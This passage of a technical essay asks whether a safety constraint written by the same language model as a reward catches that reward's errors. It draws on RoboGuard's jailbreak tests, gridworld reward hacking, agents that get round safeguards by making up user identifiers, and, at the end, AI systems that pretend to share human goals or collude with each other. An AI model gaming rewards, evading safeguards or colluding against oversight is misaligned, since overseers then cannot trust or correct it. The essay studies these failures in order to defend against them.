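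Each model wrote ten solutions per task. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave wrong answers, and discarded any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. For each task, they chose the faulty program that was hardest to detect. New tests counted as detecting the fault if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

The model's tests caught about 25 per cent of the faults when it wrote them in a new conversation with only the task description, but about 14 per cent when the faulty program was already in the conversation, as if the model had just written it. All five models did worse with the program in view, with drops ranging from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini.

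A second comparison suggests that this happens because the models made little use of the description once they could see the program. In a new conversation, models that received both the description and the faulty program caught 13.2 points fewer faults than models with the description alone. Removing the description as well lowered detection by only another 1.9 points.

Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Konstantinou and colleagues asked models to summarise the program first, to reason step by step, or to question and correct their tests after writing them. Detection stayed 13.4 to 15.5 points below the level reached from the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with the self-questioning prompt and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set caught fewer faults. Even deliberately vague descriptions of the MBPP tasks worked 10.6 to 14.0 points better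 than full descriptions with the faulty program attached.

The tests written with the program in view ran about as much of its code as the other tests, and they often triggered the fault. The researchers thought the likely problem was the tests' expected output. Such a test runs the program on an input that exposes the fault but lists the wrong output as correct. The tray robot's constraint fails in the same way because it checks the right variable against the wrong number.

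These figures resemble a conditional miss rate, because every program in the experiment was faulty. The tests missed about 86 per cent of faults when the program was in view and 75 per cent when it wasn't. Choosing hard faults raised both numbers. Most of the misses remained when the program was out of view and its faults couldn't be copied, but the experiment can't separate shared misreadings from oversights or weak testing.

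Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied formal specifications, which are closer to constraints. A formal specification states in a precise language what a program must do, and a separate tool tries to prove that the program does it. They collected 1,403 C programs for 500 contest problems, and 903 of the programs gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each wrote a specification from the written requirement and a program, without being told whether the program was correct. For a wrong program, a faithful specification should make the proof fail.

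Each model produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. The most dangerous outcome was a successful proof, because the tool then certified a faulty program, as it did in 185 of 2,709 attempts. In 111 of these cases the specification followed the program's wrong behaviour, and in 74 it was too weak to expose the fault. The difference was clearest for GPT-5.5, with 27 specifications that followed the wrong behaviour and 6 that were too weak, while DeepSeek-v4-pro was nearly even at 36 and 33. The other unsuccessful attempts mostly had invalid syntax, stated the requirement wrongly in some other way, or were too complex to classify.

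The sorting into misled and weak is approximate because it relied on test runs that agreed only moderately with human judgement. People wrote the faulty programs, so the models were misled by errors they had not made. Having a different model write the constraint would not prevent this if that model had access to the reward.

Wang and colleagues also had the models work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before they saw the program. This barely changed the total number of faithful specifications for wrong programs, from 676 to 680. Several rounds of revision using the proof tool's results raised the total to 799, although GPT-5.5's count fell from 256 to 251. A failed proof doesn't show whether the program or the specification is wrong, so a model may "repair" a correct specification until it fits the faulty program.

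### Tests written without seeing the code

To rule out copying, Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the specification alone. They ran each model's tests on the developers' correct code and, where available, on that model's own wrong code for the same request.

| Model | Test suites that passed the correct code | Test suites that failed the wrong code | Projects with wrong code to test |
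|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |

Claude Fable 5's tests missed most of its own errors, and GLM-5.2's caught most of them. The samples are small, so the share that Claude Fable 5's tests catch could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 29 per cent. High detection also came with many false alarms. GPT-5.6's tests rejected about half of the wrong programs but accepted fewer than a third of the correct ones, so a rejection was weak evidence of a fault. Operators would notice a constraint with that many false alarms because it would keep stopping the robot for no reason, but they would get no sign that a constraint was too lax until someone got hurt.

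### From tests to constraints

None of these experiments had a model write a reward and a constraint for the same task, so their relevance here depends on how similar the jobs are. A cost function, like a test, compares a variable with an expected value. The model takes the variable's meaning and the expected value from the same material it used to write the code that needs checking, so one mistake could enter both the reward and the constraint by any of the four routes.

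Existing systems also make copying possible, because the model writes the task and safety terms together or sees one before it writes the other. In A-LAMP the constraints come first, so an error would pass from the constraint to the reward. The experiments above tested only the opposite order, with the checking code second, and copying may be weaker or stronger when the constraints come first.

The percentages don't carry over to constraints, which should be easier to get right than tests in one respect. A test usually needs the exact answer, but a constraint only needs to exclude harm, so a generous margin can make up for a mistake. If the tray robot's model had set the required clear space at 1.20 metres instead of 0.50, the same misreading would still have left a real gap of 60 centimetres.

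A bug in an ordinary program causes trouble only when someone supplies the input that triggers it, but reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the score, including states where the constraint is wrong. The band of readings in which the tray robot touches a person without breaking its rule is only 10 centimetres wide, and a robot moving at random would rarely enter it. But the direct lane runs through that band and earns 300 more points an hour, so the trained robot enters it on every trip.

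## Which failures a constraint from the same model still catches

Even when one language model wrote both the reward and the constraint, the constraint stops harm from a mistake in the reward if it doesn't contain a matching mistake. This should happen often, for four reasons: a separate mechanism enforces the constraint, many reward errors are isolated, prohibitions may be easier to write than goals, and reward can't outweigh a hard limit. Each reason has a weakness, usually that the constraint itself may be wrong.

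### Enforcement that ignores the reward

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks the plans that a language model makes for a robot. People supply a few general rules, in this case to respect privacy, harm no one and avoid hazardous areas. RoboGuard gives a language model these rules, a list of the robot's possible actions, and the robot's map of the regions it can reach and the objects in them. The model then interprets each rule for the robot's surroundings.

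The model writes its answers in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen always, eventually or in a certain order. For example, `G(!goto(region_1))` means the robot must never go to region 1, because `G` stands for "always" and `!` for "not". To stop the robot from blocking an exit, the model can write `G(goto(exit) -> F(!goto(exit)))`, which means whenever the robot goes to the exit, it must eventually leave.

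Ordinary software in RoboGuard then joins the constraints into one formula, $\phi_{\text{safe}}$, and converts it into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state with each action in a plan. If the proposed plan ends in an accepting state, it satisfies the formula and the software lets it proceed. Otherwise, the software replaces the plan with one that satisfies the formula.

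Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output always satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$, whatever plan the robot's planner proposes. The theorem does not depend on where the plan came from, so it would also hold for a planner trained on a bad reward.

Tests of RoboGuard covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as driving into a person. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a language model's safety training. In simulation, the unguarded planner complied with 92.3 per cent of harmful requests under the most effective jailbreak. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3 per cent, or 5.2 per cent when the attacker could see the guard's internal state and adapt to it. The robot still completed every safe task. In a test on a real robot, none of the 35 harmful requests succeeded.

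These figures suggest that the guard failed in only about one in forty of the cases where the planner alone would have caused harm. GPT-4o ran both the planner and the guard, so the same model can fail at one job and still succeed at the other. The planner failed because of a deceptive prompt, which couldn't reach the guard because RoboGuard keeps user prompts away from the model that writes the constraints. A misread variable, however, would affect the model in both jobs.

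Enforcing constraints can also improve task performance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that running fixed checks before each of a software agent's actions improved both safety and task success, because some of the blocked actions would have silently corrupted data the agent needed to finish.

RoboGuard's theorem covers the formula but not the intention behind it. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on whether the inferred formula matches what the designer means by safety. They attribute the remaining failures to missing or wrong constraints. In some tests, for instance, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When they stopped the model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the constraints, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent, although the enforcement software was the same.

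RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, because a person missing from the map would be missing from both the plan and the constraints. RoboGuard's formulas refer to actions and places, so they are poorly suited to hazards that depend on speed or momentum, such as soup sliding off a tray when the robot brakes.

Proofs about other systems have the same limit. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn a driver's instructions into a safe set, the states a simulated car may be in. They proved that if the car starts out safe enough and every control action meets a certain condition, the expected probability of staying in that set over the coming seconds never drops below a chosen level. If the model makes the set too wide, the proof still holds, but the set includes unsafe states. The system can correct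 some errors later by giving the model records of earlier drives, but only if the errors show up in those records.

### A reversed sign in the warehouse robot's reward

In the first warehouse example, with a penalty of 5 points per close pass, going round the packing area earns 240 points an hour for 24 deliveries. Cutting through it earns 200, because 20 close passes take 100 points off the 300 earned for 30 deliveries.

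Suppose the language model mistakenly writes a plus instead of a minus, so each close pass adds 5 points. Cutting through earns 400 points, and going round still earns 240. The robot could earn even more by ignoring parcels and circling a packer, which would earn 1,000 points an hour at 200 close passes an hour.

A correct constraint of at most two close passes an hour rules out both behaviours. Within that limit, the robot scores highest by going round and making two deliberate passes, which earns 250 points if the passes don't reduce its deliveries. The error still makes the robot use its whole allowance, but the harm is far smaller. With a limit of zero, the robot would make no close passes. If a Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, it has to rise above 8 to make the shortcut unattractive, because it must cancel 5 for the mistaken bonus and 3 for the value of the extra deliveries.

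The sign error in the reward doesn't recur in the cost function, which only counts close passes and has no penalty whose sign could be wrong. Reward flooding, the most common fault in the audit of model-written rewards, doesn't occur in the cost function for a similar reason.

But the same reversed sign can also come from misunderstanding a variable. Suppose the simulator supplies `approach_speed`, which is positive when the robot and a person are getting closer, but the model treats positive values as moving apart. It writes a reward that adds points for positive values and a constraint that forbids values below −0.5. The reward then encourages the robot to charge at people, and the constraint only stops it from backing away quickly.

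*OptiLoop* (2026), which classifies faults in optimisation code written by language models, lists sign errors separately from constraints that are missing or cover the wrong cases. It notes that an ambiguous description can lead to either. A count of sign errors in rewards would not show how many a constraint written by the same model would catch, because some are slips in writing the code and others come from a misunderstanding that the constraint could share.

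### Whether prohibitions are easier to write than goals

Some experimental evidence suggests that a prohibition such as "don't hit anyone" carries over between tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2020) trained agents to interpret written constraints separately from the reward, and the agents could then respect those constraints in new tasks, even when the best behaviour was very different. A prohibition that people have used and corrected in many tasks is less likely to contain a new mistake than a reward written for one task.

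However, a constraint stated in one short sentence can be hard to turn into code. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) points out that more complex constraints are difficult to write mathematically, and easy to forget because a human helper would follow them without being told.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) tested the coding part in *AgentSpec*. An AgentSpec rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For example, when a robot is about to pour a liquid, one rule stops it if the target shouldn't get wet. The researchers had OpenAI's o1 write rules for three kinds of agent and tested those rules on dangerous scenarios.

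Precision is the share of blocked actions that were dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous actions that the rules blocked. For simulated robots, the abstract reports a precision of 95.56 per cent and a recall of 70.96 per cent. But the results section also describes 95.56 per cent as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is normally called recall. The rules therefore missed either about 29 per cent of the hazards or about 4 per cent, depending on which description is right. For agents that run code, the rules stopped 87.26 per cent of risky programs, and for self-driving cars they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. The paper gives no precision for these two domains.

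Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, provide a newer comparison between rules written by GPT-5 and rules written by people. Each rule describes an incident in plain language, and the agent checks after each step whether one has happened. The table shows the share of dangerous cases that each set of rules caught. The last column comes from adding up their results for the individual risk categories.

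| Agent | AgentSpec, rules by o1 | AIR, rules by GPT-5 | AIR, rules by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs code | 87.3% | 84.6% | 95.6% |
| Simulated robot | 71.0% or 95.6% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Uses a web browser | Not tested | 88.6% | 93.6% |
| Drives a car | 5 of 8 scenarios | Not tested | Not tested |

Many of the misses came from rules that were too specific. One rule by o1 protected only the system files mentioned in its examples. Another was meant to keep unsuitable objects off a hot stove but didn't cover a kettle full of wine. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only to the fast lane. Similarly, GPT-5's rule about putting a metal fork in a microwave could miss other dangerous objects.

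Rules that were too broad caused false alarms. For example, o1 turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids into a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. *AutoSpec* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, since cautious rules block harmless actions and permissive ones miss new dangers.

Low recall is the more serious problem for a constraint on a trained agent. Someone will probably notice a dry plant, but the agent will learn to exploit a missed hazard if that earns more reward. Suppose five dangerous shortcuts each earn more than the safe route, and the rules catch each one with a probability of 0.71, independently of the others. The agent can learn any shortcut the rules miss, so they have to catch all five. The chance of that is $0.71^5$, or about 18 per cent. With a recall of 95.56 per cent, it would be about 80 per cent.

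PROCO's test for model-written cost functions also puts catching violations ahead of avoiding false alarms. If no candidate passes within the allowed attempts, Xue and colleagues choose the one that recognised the most violations, while also considering the number of false alarms. Too many false alarms can still be dangerous if they lead operators to loosen the constraint or switch it off.

In all of these tests, the model had help that it wouldn't have if it worked alone. In AgentSpec, the researchers wrote ten guidelines for the robots, took the descriptions of risky code from an existing benchmark and used traffic laws for the cars. Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-5 examples of the dangerous tasks. The results therefore measure how well a model can code a prohibition once people have identified the danger, not how often it would think of the danger itself or miss one that it had also left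 out of a reward.

### Limits that reward cannot outweigh

Unlike a penalty, a hard limit isn't weighed against the rest of the reward. Osei (2026) gives an exact version of this argument in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A simulated robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts squares without visible dirt, so covering dirt with a rug scores as well as taking it to the bin. The robot trained on this reward covered two patches and took none to the bin.

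Osei then defined a cost of 1 for each patch the robot covers and 1 for any dirt it is still carrying at the end. These are the only ways to remove dirt from view without delivering it, so in every run

$$\text{patches that disappear from view} = \text{patches delivered} + \text{cost}$$

If a mechanism keeps the cost at or below $K$, the number of patches delivered to the bin must be at least the number that disappear from the sensor's view minus $K$. This holds in every run, however much the reward favours rugs. If $K$ were zero, every patch the sensor no longer detects would be in the bin.

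The experiment tested a weaker arrangement, with a fixed penalty of 2 points per unit of cost. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two patches, but was still carrying a third when the run ended. The cost function may not explain all of the improvement, because half of each training batch came from demonstrations of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version, newer data overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards the first robot's level.

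The guarantee also depends on the cost function counting every trick. Osei designed the grid and knew both tricks. Suppose the robot could also push dirt under a shelf, and the cost function didn't count that. The limit would still hold, the sensor would report a clean floor, and the bin could stay empty. Training would steer the robot towards the shelf because the limit rules out the rug. If a model failed to account for the shelf in the reward, it might well make the same omission in the cost function.

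Software agents can find gaps in a rule even without further training. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which agents found other unsafe paths after a safeguard blocked direct violations. Some got past identity checks by making up user identifiers.

Standard training also enforces limits only loosely. In the densest traffic that Tetteh and Fleming simulated, 39.2 per cent of test episodes exceeded the cost budget. A shield is stricter, but *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the shield's guarantee also depends on continuous enforcement.

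*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward, so constraints don't catch every reward error. For example, the robot that moves one parcel back and forth all day doesn't violate a rule about keeping away from people.

### Whether people check less carefully

A constraint may also lead people to review the reward less carefully. An engineer who sees a safety penalty in the reward and a matching cost function beside it, as in the tray robot's code, may assume the match shows that both are correct.

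Some related evidence comes from people who inspect images one after another. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* explains that the second inspector is more likely to make less effort when the first is very reliable. Earlier studies found no such effect with a moderately reliable partner, and a poor partner can make people try harder.

If code review works the same way, people would check least carefully when a constraint has a good record. A constraint written by the same model as the reward can build that record by catching isolated slips, then fail on the first misunderstanding that affects both functions. This is an analogy, since the inspectors examined images, not rewards or constraints.

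### Failure types

The table applies to cases where the same model wrote both the reward and the constraint, except for the row on deceptive prompts, where the model wrote a plan instead of a reward.

| Failure | Does the constraint catch it? |
|---|---|
| A slip in the reward alone, such as a reversed sign or a delivery counted twice | Yes, if the constraint is correct and something enforces it |
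| Useless but harmless behaviour, such as moving one parcel back and forth | No, because it breaks no safety rule |
| A deceptive prompt that reaches the planner but not the author of the constraint | Usually; at most 5.2 per cent of attacks succeeded in the simulations by Ravichandran and colleagues |
| A danger that people have named but the reward ignores | Often, but the model's rule may be too narrow |
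| A misread variable or instruction | No, unless a wide safety margin makes up for the error |
| A hazard that the model overlooked in both | No |
| A gap in the specification, simulator or map | No, unless tests on real data reveal it; a different author could miss it too |
| An error copied from one function into the other | No, unless a wide safety margin makes up for the error |
| A trick that the constraint doesn't cover | No, and training makes the trick more likely if it pays |
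| A correct limit that applies only to the average | Partly, because single runs can go far over it |

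## Calculating what a correlated second safeguard is worth

How much protection the constraint adds depends on how often the reward is wrong, how often the constraint is wrong, and how strongly the two kinds of error are correlated.

### From two error rates to a miss rate

Pick a task at random from those a language model might receive. Let $R$ be 1 if the model writes a harmful reward for it and 0 otherwise. Let $C$ be 1 if the model's constraint would let the harm through and 0 otherwise. If the reward is wrong with probability $p$ and the constraint with probability $q$, these are also the averages of $R$ and $C$. The product $RC$ is 1 only when both are wrong, so the definition of covariance gives

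$$P(\text{both wrong}) = E[RC] = E[R]\,E[C] + \mathrm{Cov}(R,C) = pq + \mathrm{Cov}(R,C)$$

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses this step to prove that if the failures of two redundant components are positively related, anyone who assumes they are independent will underestimate how often both components fail.

The size of a covariance is hard to interpret because it depends on $p$ and $q$. The correlation, $\phi$, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

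$$P(\text{both wrong}) = pq + \phi\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

Suppose $p$ and $q$ are both 0.05. If the errors are independent, $\phi$ is 0 and both functions are wrong on 0.25 per cent of tasks. The square-root term is 0.0475, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 2.375 percentage points, for a total of 2.625 per cent. Dividing by $p$ gives the conditional miss rate, which rises from 5 per cent with independent errors to 52.5 per cent with the correlation.

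| Correlation $\phi$ | Both wrong | Conditional miss rate | Harm without the constraint ÷ harm with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.725% | 14.5% | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.675% | 33.5% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.625% | 52.5% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 1 |

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for some language-model systems. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) applies a measured correlation to two steps that each fail 5 per cent of the time, and finds that both fail about 1.67 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one step fails is 8.33 per cent, compared with 9.75 per cent if the failures were independent. Correlation can therefore look like an improvement to a company that counts the tasks with any mistake in the reward or the constraint, even though harm gets through almost seven times as often as it would with independent errors.

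A more accurate model doesn't necessarily solve this. When $p$ and $q$ are equal, the conditional miss rate is $p + \phi(1-p)$, which approaches $\phi$ as errors become rare. If both error rates fall to 0.5 per cent and $\phi$ stays at 0.5, the conditional miss rate is still 50.25 per cent. Overall harm is ten times lower, but the constraint still only halves it.

It is uncertain whether $\phi$ would stay the same. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, raises a similar question about the beta-factor, reliability engineers' term for the probability that, when one component fails, the others also fail from a common cause. The sparse hardware data he cites range from 0.07 to 0.4. More testing might remove common faults along with the rest, or it might mainly remove faults found in only one component, in which case the beta-factor would rise as components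 improved. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way.

A constraint that is wrong less often than the reward can't miss all of the reward's errors. If the reward is wrong on 5 per cent of tasks and the constraint on 1 per cent, both are wrong on at most 1 per cent, so the conditional miss rate can't exceed 20 per cent. This favours short, simple constraints, which are likely to have lower error rates.

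An independent author can also be much less accurate than the model and still provide more protection. With $\phi$ at 0.5, the model's own constraint misses 52.5 per cent of the harm from bad rewards, while a constraint from an independent author who makes mistakes on 20 per cent of tasks misses 20 per cent.

### Why separate authors still fail together

Users of N-version programming hope that the separate teams' programs will fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely even if the teams never communicate. Their model randomly picks programs from all those that programmers might write for a specification, then randomly picks an input. For each input $x$, $\theta(x)$ is the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it, which later work calls the input's difficulty. The same reasoning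 applies if $x$ is a task and $\theta(x)$ is the chance that an author gets it wrong.

On any one task, two separate authors fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. The average over all tasks is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \left(E[\theta(X)]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))$$

If the failures were independent, the answer would be the squared mean. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every task is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

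Two coins illustrate the effect. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the tosses are independent within each condition. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent overall.

The effect is much larger when a few tasks are very hard. Suppose an author fails with probability 0.01 on 90 per cent of tasks and 0.41 on the other 10 per cent. The average is still 0.05, but two such authors both fail on 1.69 per cent of tasks (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41²). The squared mean accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this and the variance for 1.44, which corresponds to a $\phi$ of about 0.3.

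Littlewood points out that when one of two pumps fails to start, conditions are probably harsh for both. Similarly, a faulty reward is evidence that the task is hard. In the example above, 82 per cent of an author's failures occur on the hard tenth of tasks, so when one author has failed, the other fails with probability 0.338 (0.82 × 0.41 + 0.18 × 0.01).

Errors can be rare and still highly dependent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example with five inputs and four possible programs. One input makes up 99 per cent of use, and every program handles it correctly. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58 per cent of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would both fail 0.0034 per cent of the time, but they both fail 0.37 per cent of the time, about 110 times as often. When one program fails, the other also fails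 64 per cent of the time.

Adding programs by different authors helps, but less than it would if the programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee modeled programs that decide by majority vote, assuming a hypothetical spread of difficulty across inputs and an average failure probability of 2 in 10,000 per program. Five programs would bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion if they failed independently, but under Eckhardt and Lee's assumptions it would take seventeen. On any input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

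Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation could describe shared errors, because their probability varies with the input. In the example where both authors fail on 1.69 per cent of tasks overall, they both fail on 16.8 per cent of the hard tasks and 0.01 per cent of the easy ones. A company with mostly hard tasks would get far less protection than the average suggests.

### When the two jobs are hard on different tasks

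Eckhardt and Lee gave both authors the same difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written with different methods, which may be hard to get right on different inputs. With $\theta_R$ as the difficulty of writing the reward and $\theta_C$ as that of writing the constraint, the formula becomes

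$$P(\text{both wrong}) = E[\theta_R(X)]\,E[\theta_C(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_R(X), \theta_C(X))$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose the reward and the constraint are each hard on a tenth of tasks, with the same error probabilities as before, but never on the same tasks. Both are easy on 80 per cent of tasks, where the probability that both are wrong is 0.01 × 0.01. One is hard and the other easy on the remaining 20 per cent, where that probability is 0.41 × 0.01. The overall probability that both are wrong is 0.09 per cent, lower than the 0.25 per cent under independence.

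This matters because a reward and a constraint do different jobs, whereas two programs written for one specification solve the same problem and are likely to be hard to write in the same places. A reward that has to balance speed, energy use and accuracy may be hard to write even when the rule against touching people is easy, so one model can have quite different difficulty functions for the two. But a misleading variable name, such as `human_dist` for the tray robot, makes both hard to write.

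The result depends on how much the hard tasks overlap. If half of the tasks that are hard for the reward are also hard for the constraint, both are wrong on 0.89 per cent of tasks. If a tenth are, which is the overlap expected by chance, the rate is 0.25 per cent, the same as for independent errors. The rate falls below that only if the hard tasks overlap less than they would by chance.

Giving two safeguards different jobs is not enough to establish that their failures have a low correlation. Some protection systems have channels that measure different things, such as temperature and pressure. Their sensors are then less likely to fail together, but the designers of both channels may still find the same situations hard to handle. Littlewood and colleagues therefore ask for positive evidence before anyone claims a low correlation. They saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in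 a real application.

Failures can also be negatively correlated. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes pairs of programs that computed the same yes-or-no value. The fault in one could only produce a wrong 1 and the fault in the other only a wrong 0, so they were never wrong on the same input. Similarly, a constraint that erred only by being too strict might stop the robot unnecessarily, but it would never let through the harm from a bad reward. PROCO's instruction to be "a little more conservative" shifts errors toward strictness.

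Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, make a stronger argument for a simple second safeguard. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code. A hardwired backup does much less and is simple enough that it may have no design faults at all. A backup without faults never fails, so the whole system can fail only if the main system fails and the backup has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does. The probability of failure is then at most

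$$p_A \times p_B$$

where $p_A$ is the chance that the main system fails when needed and $p_B$ is the chance that the backup has any fault. For example, a main system that fails once in a thousand uses and a backup with a 5 per cent chance of a fault would together fail at most once in 20,000 uses. No one has to show that the two fail on different inputs.

The multiplication works when both probabilities are known. An assessor who is unsure of them has to average the product over their possible values. If high values of one tend to go with high values of the other, that average is larger than the product of the two separate averages. Such a correlation is likely when one language model writes both functions, because misreading the task makes both more likely to be wrong.

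Littlewood and Rushby also assume that the backup's safety requirements are correct. A model that misreads `human_dist` could write flawless code for the wrong rule. They mention a similar weakness in aircraft, where the software that processes sensor data can defeat otherwise different backups. In 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor method for filtering false spikes out of sensor readings.

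### When both come from one conversation

Both software models assume that the authors work in isolation. A language model comes closest to this when it writes the reward and the constraint in separate conversations. The language model's general weaknesses still make some tasks hard in both conversations, but a chance misreading in one can't carry over to the other.

Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, add influences that reach both authors, such as a change to the specification. If $E$ stands for these shared influences, the probability that both are wrong on task $x$ is

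$$\theta_{RC}(x) = \theta_R(x)\,\theta_C(x) + \mathrm{Cov}\left(\theta_{R;E}(x),\,\theta_{C;E}(x)\right)$$

Here $\theta_{R;E}(x)$ and $\theta_{C;E}(x)$ are the difficulties for particular values of the shared influences. When the model writes both functions in one conversation, its interpretation of the task is one such influence. Suppose it misreads a hard task in 41 per cent of conversations, and a misreading makes any function written in that conversation wrong. Both functions would then be wrong on 41 per cent of hard tasks if written in one conversation, but on only 16.8 per cent if written in separate ones.

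The table compares the arrangements using invented numbers. In every row, the reward and the constraint are each wrong on 5 per cent of tasks, so an engineer who measured the two error rates separately would see no difference between the rows.

| Arrangement | Both wrong | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations, hard on different tasks | 0.09% | 1.8% |
| Independent errors | 0.25% | 5% |
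| Separate conversations, half of the hard tasks in common | 0.89% | 17.8% |
| Separate conversations, hard on the same tasks | 1.69% | 33.8% |
| One conversation, hard on the same tasks, every misreading shared | 4.11% | 82.2% |

Shared influences can also be useful. Salako and Strigini point out that correcting an error in the specification removes a likely cause of faults in both programs, although it may also lead both teams to see the problem in the same way. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 aircraft because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication that helps catch errors in requirements. For the tray robot, every author should get a note that `human_dist` runs from centre to centre, even if it makes their work more alike. The important quantity is how often both functions are wrong, and better information can reduce it even if it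 raises the correlation.

### Training looks for rare gaps

All of these models treat the inputs as random draws from a fixed distribution. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a reliability figure applies only to the environment where it was measured, because another environment may produce a different mix of inputs. Reinforcement learning also changes the mix. For example, training led the tray robot to go through a narrow gap in the constraint every time it made a trip.

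Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A robot can choose between 1,000 routes. The constraint permits all of them, but one brings the robot into contact with a packer. The faulty reward gives that route 1 point more than the others, which all earn the same. Suppose the trained robot picks each route with a probability proportional to $e^{kr}$, where $r$ is the route's reward and $k$ measures how strongly training has favoured reward. If the dangerous routes make up a share $\varepsilon$ of all routes, the robot takes one on this share of its trips:

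$$\frac{\varepsilon e^{k}}{1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon e^{k}}$$

| Strength of training $k$ | Trips on the dangerous route |
|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 96% |

On randomly chosen test routes, the constraint would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. That figure is accurate for an untrained robot, but the fully trained robot hits the packer on almost every trip. Making the gap smaller only delays the problem. If one route in 1,000 is dangerous, the robot takes a dangerous route on half its trips when $k$ reaches 6.9. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, this happens when $k$ reaches 9.2.

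Real training algorithms don't follow this curve exactly, and a robot that never tries the dangerous route can't learn that it brings more reward. But a robot that chose routes at random for 10,000 episodes would take the dangerous one about ten times. If the reward were correct and penalized contact with a packer, training would teach the robot to avoid the gap. A rare gap in the constraint is therefore dangerous mainly when the reward is also wrong there.

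For a trained agent, a constraint should count as wrong in $q$ if it has any gap, however small, that the agent can reach and the reward makes attractive. Suppose a task involves 50 kinds of situation, and the constraint has a 0.1 per cent chance of a gap in each, independently of the others. About 4.9 per cent of such constraints have at least one gap, so $q$ can be that high if the reward favours every gap.

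### Shared failure modes in AI alignment

The same problem affects defence in depth, the approach of making AI systems safe by combining several imperfect methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together with probability one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.1, so nine of the ten techniques add nothing.

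Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques, which are methods to keep AI systems from causing harm. They asked whether each technique might fail under each of seven conditions. One condition is that a system learns early in training to pretend to share human goals. Another is that judging an answer is not much easier than producing it. A third is that good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

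The three techniques that are cheapest to use shared the most failure modes: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI system, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. All three could fail under the same five conditions, and the two that use AI supervisors could also fail if the systems colluded.

Of the seven techniques, training on AI ratings is the closest to having one language model write both the reward and the constraint. Dung and Mai note that it can work even when the system in training and the system that rates it start from the same model. They list collusion as a risk here, but the two systems could also share a misreading without colluding.

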